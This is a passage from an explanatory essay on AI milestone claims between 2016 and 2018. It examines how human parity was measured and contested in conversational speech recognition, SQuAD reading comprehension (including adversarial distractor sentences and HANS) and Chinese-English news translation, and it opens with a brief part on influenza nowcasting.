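They then corrected Google's estimates with a model that also used the previous three weeks of official data. Outside 2012–13, this cut the mean squared error by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for a forecast from official data alone. For 2012–13, it cut the error by 89%, from 5.753 to 0.617 (the paper's abstract gives 80%). Google could therefore have avoided its worst failure with data that the CDC was already publishing. In that season, though, the forecast from official data alone had an error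 of 0.431, so adding search data still made the estimate worse.

ARGO ("AutoRegression with Google search information") combines searches with recent and seasonal flu data and refits itself every week, according to *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applies it to eight Latin American countries and fits it on the latest 104 weeks. If people start searching differently, the model's weights change within weeks instead of years. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* reports that ARGO beat a model using only past CDC figures, although this version also used electronic health records. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, report 30% less error than the best alternative they tested on data from 2009 to 2018. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021), in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state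 level influenza epidemics*, report an average error reduction of 28% for individual states.

ARGO's developers tested it using only the data that would have been available in each past week, which is a stricter test than fitting old seasons. But they designed it after Google's failure, so they knew which problems it had to handle. Kandula and Shaman offer some evidence from later seasons. Their own search-based estimates had no large errors in 2017–18 or 2018–19, when outbreaks were unusually large and long.

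## Had speech recognition matched people by 2017?

By 2017, the best speech recognition systems made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on one well-known set of phone calls between strangers. On calls between friends and relatives, they made about 50% more mistakes than a careful transcriber. In a 2018 contest on dinner-party recordings, the best entry made 47 errors for every 100 words spoken. A 2020 study of five commercial services found almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers.

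The main problems were that the test recordings covered only a small part of how people talk, and that the human score researchers wanted to beat depended on how carefully the transcribers worked. With Google Flu Trends, the main problem had been change over time.

### Counting the errors in a transcript

The usual metric for speech recognition is word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a reference transcript, which people made by listening to the recording. It counts substitutions (S), where the system wrote the wrong word, deletions (D), where it left a word out, and insertions (I), where it added one. It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the reference:

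word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "I think he was going to call him on Monday" and the system writes "think he is going to call him on a Monday", it has dropped "I", replaced "was" with "is" and added "a". That is three errors for the ten words spoken, or a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can go above 100%.

Word error rate gives every error the same weight. In the example, dropping "I" does little harm, but writing "is" for "was" turns an old plan into a current one. The rate is therefore a proxy for how useful a transcript is.

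### Microsoft's claim

Phone conversations were long among the hardest kinds of speech to transcribe, because people hesitate, correct themselves and speak informally. The best-known test recordings come from Switchboard, a collection of phone calls from the 1990s. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that the word error rate on Switchboard fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. It puts the human rate at about 4%.

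Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft doubted the 4% figure. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), they trace it to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. They measured the human error rate themselves, on the same recordings they used to test their system.

They used a test that NIST put together in 2000, which has two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

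Microsoft's system used neural networks called acoustic models to estimate which speech sounds were present in each fraction of a second. It combined these estimates with a simple language model, which rates how likely a word is to follow the words before it, and listed up to 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. More powerful language models then rescored the candidates. Microsoft ran this process with several acoustic models, trained on about 2,000 hours of phone calls, and merged the results by a weighted vote on each word.

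In the February 2017 revision of the paper, the combined system had a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for the professional transcribers. The first version gave 5.9% and 11.1% for the system, and both versions reported that the system had reached human parity.

The result was a tie. On Switchboard, a lead of 0.1 percentage points is about 20 words. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who belonged to the Microsoft team, applied the usual statistical tests in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* and found no significant difference between the system and the transcribers. They also report that the individual models had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard, so no single model would have tied with the transcribers. The claim to have matched people depended on combining models, much as the winning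 Netflix entry did.

The system and people also made similar mistakes. Speakers who were hard for the system were usually hard for people (the correlation between the two error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome). Both made most of their errors on short words. At a speech technology conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the system, and asked which was the person's. Visitors chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

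The system's one distinctive mistake was that it often took a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". Speakers use "uh" to make the other person wait and "uh-huh" to let them go on. The confusion accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of word error rate.

### What the human score measured

Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription company every week, and one week the team added the NIST test to the batch without comment. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and another listened again and corrected the text. They heard the same short clips as the system, from one side of the call at a time, so they could not use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word. The team then removed differences in spelling and formatting between the human transcripts and the reference. It did this partly by trial and error, which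 Stolcke and Droppo describe as a kind of cheating in the transcribers' favour.

This procedure is a fair test of whether a company that buys routine transcripts would get worse ones from the system, but not of how well people can transcribe a phone call when they try. Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM and Appen, a transcription company, suspected that people could do better (*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017).

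Appen chose three native speakers of American English with good records and trained them to follow the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each transcribed the whole test independently, listening to the audio three or four times and taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech. A senior transcriber then checked all three versions. The table gives word error rates on the NIST 2000 test.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
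|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, revised 2016 paper | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Appen transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |

Saon and colleagues took the best transcriber's error rates, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as the human level. They concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. Choosing the best of three transcribers after seeing the scores makes human accuracy look slightly better, since the three averaged 5.3% and 7.4%. The conclusion about CallHome holds either way, because even the worst of the three, before the senior transcriber's check, had an error rate of 8.7% there, well below either company's system.

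Most of the disagreement about CallHome concerns words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. Xiong and colleagues report that the transcribers omitted 6.5% of the words on CallHome and the system omitted 3.3%. The transcribers made 4.8 substitutions and insertions per 100 words, and the system made 7.9, so the transcribers were more accurate when they wrote something down. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people prefer not to write words they are unsure of, or that the work leaves them too little time. The Appen transcribers omitted far fewer words. According to Stolcke and Droppo, they could also hear the whole conversation, which would help with names and unfamiliar ways of speaking.

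Human scores also vary because the reference is a human transcript of unclear speech. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produced the reference transcripts, compared its own transcribers on a similar test from 2003. They disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. A system with a 6% error rate would do better or worse than people depending on which figure its developers chose. Stolcke and Droppo asked how much effort the human transcribers should be allowed, and a similar question came up in 2018 when companies claimed to match people at reading comprehension.

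Microsoft's team later narrowed its claim. In the journal version of the 2016 paper, retitled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong and colleagues describe their baseline as the error rate for "commercial bulk transcription" and conclude that systems with enough matched training data are approximating human parity.

### Familiar voices

Saon and colleagues' second objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight conversations. They wrote that acoustic models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training. A system trained on most of the voices in a test may do better on it than it would with new callers.

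Stolcke and Droppo, who think the overlap was an oversight in the selection of the test, checked whether it mattered by comparing their system with human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices. The system's average error rate was 5.9% on the familiar speakers and 7.5% on the four new ones. The transcribers had similar rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were harder to understand. Comparing the system with people is a good method because it separates a speaker's difficulty from the system's experience of that speaker. The system's results alone would look like evidence of memorisation. Four people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the overlap, though.

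Results on other recordings suggest that the test was unusually easy for the systems. To check for overfitting to the NIST 2000 test, Saon and colleagues also ran their models on four older test sets that researchers had not used for more than a decade. One component of IBM's system had an error rate of 7.2% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test and between 9.6% and 10.7% on the four others. One of those was the 2003 test, on which careful transcribers had disagreed about only 4.1% to 4.5% of words, so it was probably no harder for people than Switchboard. This comparison is loose because the human figures for the two tests come from different procedures. Either familiar voices or many years of tuning on the same two hours of speech could explain the lower error rate on Switchboard, and these results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

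CallHome differed from Switchboard in style as well as in speakers, because relatives tend to talk less formally than strangers. Almost all the training data consisted of calls between strangers. IBM trained its system on 1,960 hours of these calls and 15 hours of CallHome recordings. The system's error rate nearly doubled, from 5.5% on Switchboard to 10.3% on CallHome, while the best Appen transcriber's rose by a third. Microsoft's system had error rates of 37.5% and 64.7% on two callers in the CallHome test. Each shared one end of the line with someone who did most of the talking, and the system assumed that only one person was speaking at each end.

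### The 2017 result

In August 2017, Microsoft announced that its system had reached a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as Appen's best transcriber. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes. Microsoft added another type of acoustic model, expanded the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000, and added language models that took account of everything the two callers had said so far. These language models gave the system some of the context that the Appen transcribers had used.

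On Switchboard, the claim of parity was now fairly strong. The system had matched the best of three careful transcribers and done slightly better than their average, although most of the speakers were also in its training data. The 2017 paper reports no result for CallHome, the other part of the test, where IBM's best error rate that year was 10.3% and the best Appen transcriber's was 6.8%. The paper describes human performance as a range that depends on how much effort the transcribers make.

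Microsoft's full announcement made clear that the milestone applied to a particular kind of phone call. Microsoft said that systems did not yet match people in noisy places with distant microphones, on accented speech, or on languages and speaking styles with little training data. It added that transcribing words was not the same as understanding them.

### Dinner parties

Speech is easier for a system to recognize on a phone call than through a voice assistant in a kitchen, partly because the speaker's mouth is close to the microphone and each end of the call arrives on its own channel. CHiME, a series of contests on speech in difficult conditions, tested systems without these advantages.

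For *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*, Barker, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) recorded 20 dinner parties in real homes. Each party lasted at least two hours, during which four friends cooked, ate and then sat in another room, talking about whatever they liked. Six Microsoft Kinect devices, each with four microphones, recorded them from around the home. The friends also wore microphones at their ears, which gave the transcribers a clear signal. The organisers banned television and recorded music for copyright reasons, so a real evening at home could be noisier.

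The organisers' best starter system had a word error rate of 81.3% on the distant microphones and 47.9% on the worn ones, so distance explains about 33 percentage points of the error. Even the 47.9% is several times the error rate on phone calls, partly because guests talk over one another. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) estimates that more than one person was speaking in about 22% of the training recordings, 40% of the development recordings and 25% of the final test. The training data was also small, with about 40 hours of parties, or 1,300 hours if each of the 32 microphones is counted separately.

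These scores came with help that no product would have. The organisers told each system who was speaking, where that person was, and when each utterance began and ended. *CHiME-6 Challenge* (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) used the same recordings to measure the effect of this help. Its starter system had an error rate of 61.2% when given the speaker turns and 77.9% when it had to work them out itself, using the same method of cleaning up the sound. With the turns supplied and a better method of separating overlapping voices, the rate was 51.3%. The best entry in the previous contest had reached 46.6%, also with the turns supplied.

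Neither CHiME paper gives a human error rate for the distant microphones. People might also struggle to follow four friends recorded from across a room, so the contest did not measure how far the systems were behind people. Its results do show that an error rate near 5% on phone calls does not predict performance across a room, where many people use voice assistants.

### Black and white speakers

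A test on phone conversations can also hide differences between groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested services that Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft sold or built into their products. Researchers had already found racial gaps in other kinds of machine learning, including face recognition.

The recordings came from two collections of interviews by linguists. One covers 73 Black speakers in the rural town of Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. Many of them speak, to some degree, African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. The other covers 42 white speakers in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The team cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, then matched clips from the two collections by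 length and by the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 clips from each collection and 19.8 hours of speech in total. The team used existing transcripts by human experts as the reference.

Averaged over the five services, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Apple's rates may have been higher because its service transcribed speech as it arrived, whereas the others appeared to process each clip as a whole. Microsoft had also led on Switchboard, which fits the general finding that rankings hold up better than scores when the test data change. Even for white speakers, Microsoft's error rate was about three times its 5.1% on Switchboard, although the product may not have been the system tested there.

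Averages understate the practical difference, because a transcript with too many errors may be useless. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers. Black men had the highest error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause by counting features of African American Vernacular English in 50 clips from each of the three places where the Black speakers lived. The table shows the average number of these features per word and the median error rate for each place.

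| Place | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not counted |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not counted |

The more of these features the speakers used, the worse the services did. Their error rate for Black speakers in Rochester, who used few of the features, was close to their rate for the white Californians. The Black and white speakers came from different interview projects, so differences in recording quality could have caused part of the gap. But the Rochester interviews belonged to the same project as those in Princeville and Washington and had a much lower error rate, which is some evidence against that explanation.

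The dialect could cause errors through its words and grammar, which the language model handles, or through its pronunciation, which the acoustic model handles. Missing vocabulary did not explain the errors. Google's service, for example, had in its vocabulary at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used.

To examine grammar, Koenecke and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that could plausibly come next at each point, according to a language model. A model that gave every next word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. The companies did not publish their language models, so the team used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. Standard grammar was more predictable to these models. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 on "he a pastor" and 67 on "he's a pastor". Over all the clips, however, its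 perplexity was lower for Black speakers (45) than for white speakers (55), because the Black speakers used fewer different words. On this evidence, their speech should have been slightly easier for the services to transcribe.

Finally, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers in the recordings had both said, word for word. The gap in error rates was as large as before. Since the words were identical, the difference had to come from the sound, and they concluded that the fault lay in the acoustic models. They recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English. As with CallHome, the systems did worse on ways of talking that were probably scarce in their training data.

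Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that voice technology's failures to understand African American participants made them feel like outsiders.

### Later systems

The gap for distant microphones has narrowed. *The CHiME-8 DASR Challenge for Generalizable and Array Agnostic Distant Automatic Speech* (2024) reports that the best system in the main track of CHiME-7 reduced errors by about 30% compared with the CHiME-6 results. A reduction of that size would turn 60 errors per 100 words into 42. Scoring was stricter than for phone calls, because a correct word counted as an error if the system assigned it to the wrong speaker. All the entrants used end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns sound into text, whereas most CHiME-6 teams had used separate acoustic and language models.

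CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 also changed what the contest rewarded. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of the two rounds, says their organisers made generalisation a core principle and encouraged entrants to build on large pre-trained models. It also considers judging systems by meeting summaries made from their transcripts, which is closer to what many users want than a count of wrong words.

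Medical conversations remain difficult for speech recognition. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on talk between nurses and patients during home visits. Amazon's general service was the most accurate overall, with a median word error rate of 39%, though its average was 59% because some transcripts were much worse than the rest. Whisper, a model from OpenAI, had a median of 84%. Amazon's service had an error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The study attributes the errors on short utterances mainly to words that the service recognised correctly but assigned to the wrong person, often when people spoke quickly or at the same time. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for Switchboard, where each caller has a separate channel. But assigning words to the wrong person is a serious error for a nurse who needs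 to know whether the patient or a relative said "yes".

The gap between Black and white speakers is harder to bring up to date. Koenecke and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2019, so their figures describe the services as they were before then and don't show how much the companies have narrowed the gap since.

Newer models can also make a kind of mistake that barely raises the word error rate. Microsoft's 2016 system most often inserted short words such as "a", "is" and "I". Models such as Whisper generate text in much the same way as a chatbot, and can insert a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. If a model transcribes a 2,000-word medical consultation perfectly but adds an invented ten-word sentence, its word error rate is 0.5%, about a tenth of the best human error rate on Switchboard. The rate is the same even if that sentence says the patient is taking a drug that nobody mentioned.

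## Did machines read better than people in 2018?

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft did slightly better than people on one of the two scores in a reading test called the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Alibaba's lead was 13 questions out of 9,533. On the other score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, people were still ahead.

The human baseline was probably too low, because it came from single crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) answering quickly. The test was also much narrower than the headlines suggested. Every answer was in a short paragraph, and systems could often find it by looking for words similar to those in the question. When researchers changed the test so that this method led to wrong answers, the systems' scores fell much further than people's.

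### How SQuAD works

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the SQuAD test at Stanford from 536 articles, picked at random from the 10,000 that ranked highest in English Wikipedia by the links pointing to them. Crowdworkers spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answer to each. This produced 107,785 questions. The team used 80% of the articles for training and 10% for development, and kept the last 10% as a secret test set.

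The answer is always a span, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph's text. For example, one paragraph says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Spans make automatic scoring easy, but they also make the task simpler than ordinary question answering, because a system only has to select the right words from a paragraph that is guaranteed to contain them.

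The crowdworkers could see the paragraph while they wrote their questions. The team asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. Of the 192 questions the team checked by hand, most differed from the text in sentence structure, but only 14% required combining information from more than one sentence.

### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two metrics, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the answer is identical to one of the reference answers. F1 measures how many words the two answers share:

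precision = shared words / words in the given answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and someone answers "monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Without "the", the reference has four words, and both words of the answer are among them. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 1/1.5 = 0.67. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. The test score is the average over all questions, usually written as a number out of 100.

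### Where the human score came from

To get a human score, Rajpurkar's team asked at least two more crowdworkers to answer each question in the development and test sets, at a suggested speed of five questions in two minutes. Each question then had at least three answers, and the team scored the second, as the human attempt, against the others. The human scores on the test set were 77.0% for exact match and 86.8 for F1.

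According to Rajpurkar and colleagues, most mismatches were like the monsoon example, where two people agreed on the answer but highlighted slightly different stretches of text. Exact match counts this as an error, the same as naming the wrong weather system. A system trained on tens of thousands of crowdworkers' answers can learn how much text they usually highlight, whereas the people who supplied the human score had only a short instruction to choose the shortest span that answered the question.

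The systems also had more reference answers to match. A system's answer counted as correct if it matched any of three or more reference answers, but the human answer was taken from that same set, so it was compared with as few as two. If each reference answer had an independent 60% chance of matching, an answer would match at least one of two 84% of the time and at least one of three 94% of the time. Real answers to the same question are not independent, so the actual advantage was smaller.

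Alibaba and Microsoft competed on the leaderboard for a later version, SQuAD 1.1, which had higher human scores. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists them as 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) report the same scores, rounded, in *Know What You Don't Know*. They say the baseline probably underestimates human performance because it tested a single person's answers. They don't explain why the scores rose from the first version, though more reference answers per question would have had this effect.

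Other researchers got different human scores on SQuAD. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, reports a human F1 of only 80.7, measured with its own method. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took the majority answer of three crowdworkers on 1,000 development questions and got 92.6. They also report that the best system had an F1 of 84.7 by July 2017, which is above the *NewsQA* human score but well below their own.

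### The scores of January 2018

Alibaba's system reached an exact match score of 82.440% on 11 January 2018, and Microsoft's reached 82.650%. The human score was 82.304%. The test set had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system had 7,859 exact matches, Microsoft's had 7,879 and people had 7,846. The usual margin of error for such a score is about 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the larger lead. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions came from only 46 articles and questions about the same article are not independent.

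Fortune ran a Bloomberg story on the result under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). It reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the training questions. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, the company's announcement, identifies the score as exact match but gives no F1 score. It quotes Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, on the "milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". GeekWire also reported that the programs had outperformed humans and gave only the exact-match scores.

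Alibaba's F1 score on the leaderboard was about 88.6, compared with 91.2 for people. An exact match has an F1 of 100, so the rest of each overall score must come from answers that did not match exactly. Those answers had an average F1 of about 50 for people and about 35 for Alibaba, so when people missed the exact answer, they tended to come closer to it.

Alibaba said the technology could gradually take over work in customer service, museum tutorials and answering patients' medical questions. The company had already used the underlying technology for several years to answer customers during its annual shopping festival. Neither the announcement nor the press reports give the share of those answers that were right, so they provide no evidence that the gain on SQuAD improved the service.

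### Adding a misleading sentence

Six months before the headlines, Jia and Liang had tested whether SQuAD systems could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it. Their method adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph without changing the right answer. It has four steps:

1. A program changes some of the words in the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
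2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It combines them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers fix the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

One paragraph in the test says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, one of the leading systems correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system's answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

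They ran the test on sixteen published systems, twelve of which they had not used while developing it. In the harsher version, they tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. In the milder version, they picked one at random. The table shows F1 scores.

| | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Most damaging added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
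| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The milder version is the fairer comparison, because the harsher one takes the worst of up to five attempts and so also counts people's ordinary slips against them. In the milder version, the systems lost about 29 points and people lost 3.4. In the harsher version, when four of the systems answered a question correctly at first but wrongly after a sentence was added, they took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time. The figure for people was 27.3%.

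The systems were more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the text, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. This suggests that much of its success came from matching words.

Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Jia and Liang trained one system on paragraphs with similar added sentences, and its F1 on the harsher version rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the misleading sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, little better than the 34.3 of a system without the extra training. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

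The added sentences were artificial, and people using a search engine or a help page are unlikely to see one like the Champ Bowl XXXIV example. But real documents often contain several sentences that could look like an answer. A bank's web page may list the fees for six accounts in nearly identical wording, and a system that picks the wrong fee makes the same kind of mistake.

### Removing the question or the passage

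In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) looked for a more basic shortcut by testing how well systems could do on several popular reading tests without a meaningful question or without a meaningful passage. They trained systems separately on the original data, on passages paired with random questions, and on questions paired with gibberish passages that contained the possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using exact match for SQuAD.

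| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What (news, missing names) | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |

SQuAD did very well on this check, and Kaushik and Lipton call it "unusually carefully-designed". The CNN test also held up fairly well, perhaps because its makers had replaced names with neutral labels, so a system could not rely on what it had learned about particular people or places. Who-did-What and the Children's Book Test were weaker. The Children's Book Test asks a system to fill in a missing word in a sentence after reading the 20 sentences before it. When the missing word was a preposition or a verb, one system did slightly better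 without the right 20 sentences than with them. bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, also did badly. On 14 of them, a system with no access to the real question gave the right answer more than half the time.

These results are consistent with Jia and Liang's. SQuAD systems needed both the question and the passage, but they seem to have mostly matched similar words between the two. Systems can use a shortcut like this to score well even on a test that passes Kaushik and Lipton's check.

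### Questions with no answer

Systems could rely on this kind of matching partly because every SQuAD 1.1 question had an answer in the paragraph. They only had to find the most likely span, without checking whether the text answered the question. In practice, people often ask questions that a document doesn't answer. If a patient asked whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and the page discussed only its safety for children, a system built for SQuAD 1.1 would still give an answer.

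Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote them about the existing paragraphs, choosing questions for which the text contained something that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and an unnamed 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but a system could mistake the 1940 act for one.

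The best system Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. Unlike in Jia and Liang's test, the systems had trained on the kind of questions they were tested on, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result. The paper also reports results on unanswerable questions that a program generated by changing words in existing ones. These were much easier for the systems, with a best F1 of 89.6, compared with 67.6 on the questions written by people (both on development data).

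The gap between people and the best system grew from 5.4 points to 23.2, partly because the human baseline was better. For SQuAD 2.0, the crowdworkers had a suggested minute per question instead of 24 seconds, and the human score used the majority vote of about five people. The system's own score also fell by almost 20 points, a drop that does not depend on the human baseline. In a sample of 100 "unanswerable" questions, about 7% had answers, which limits how well anyone could score.

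In late 2018, Google's BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of general text and then adapted to particular tasks, scored above the human baseline on both SQuAD 1.1 metrics. Other systems scored above the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019.

### The same shortcut in another test

BERT also did well on tests of natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were getting the tests right by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule works when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge". It fails when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply the second.

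Training on MNLI, the most popular training set, did little to correct systems that relied on the rule. MNLI contained 2,158 examples where the rule gave the right answer and 261 where it gave the wrong one. About half of the 261 had "not" or a similar word in only the first sentence, so a system could get those right with another rule of thumb.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs, to check whether systems relied on the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. The researchers tested BERT and three older systems, all trained on MNLI. BERT was right on 84% of the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, all four systems were almost always right when the rule was right. When the rule was wrong, they were usually right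 less than 10% of the time, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT was right 39% of the time on one type of pair where the rule fails, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. On the simplest type, it was always wrong, answering for example that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implied "The lawyer saw the doctor".

People found HANS harder than MNLI too. Crowdworkers were right 76% of the time on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, and three linguists were right 97% of the time on HANS. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the rule gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they were not relying on it. The 76% excludes 105 of the 200 participants, who failed simple control questions.

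The failures came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, the systems generally did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a different test of word order. This was better evidence than Jia and Liang had that retraining could weaken a shortcut. But when the team left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT got some of those types completely wrong. All the systems in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about the much larger language models that came later.

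### The claim about translation

Two months after the SQuAD headlines, Microsoft claimed human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowdworkers rated translations of single sentences from 0 to 100. Hassan and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text, and that it did not mean the translations were error-free. Their definition also makes parity easier to reach with a less sensitive test, which is less likely to detect a real difference.

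Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators and asked whether the system's version or the human one conveyed the Chinese better. For single sentences, the translators chose the system's version 103 times and the human one 86 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times and the system's 74 times, a significant difference. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its wording consistent. In one article, it called the same phone app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which might pass in a sentence on its own. When the translators judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human version for single sentences as well.

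Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the test sentences came from English news stories that a translator had put into Chinese, so the system was translating them back. This is a problem because translated text tends to be simpler, and the sentences originally written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary. Five evaluators, who saw the sentences before and after each one, ranked the human translation significantly higher for text originally in Chinese. For text originally in English, the system was slightly ahead, but not significantly. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings Microsoft had collected and found a significant human lead on the sentences originally in Chinese.

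The evaluators' expertise mattered too. On text originally in Chinese, the two professional translators saw almost three times as large a gap between the human and machine versions as the three other bilingual evaluators did. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only two professionals and they often disagreed. Still, both retests indicate that Microsoft's parity result depended on untrained raters, isolated sentences and a test set in which half the Chinese text had been translated from English. The human translators' lead reappeared when the evaluators could see the context and the text was originally Chinese.

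## Why do image classifiers lose accuracy on new photographs?

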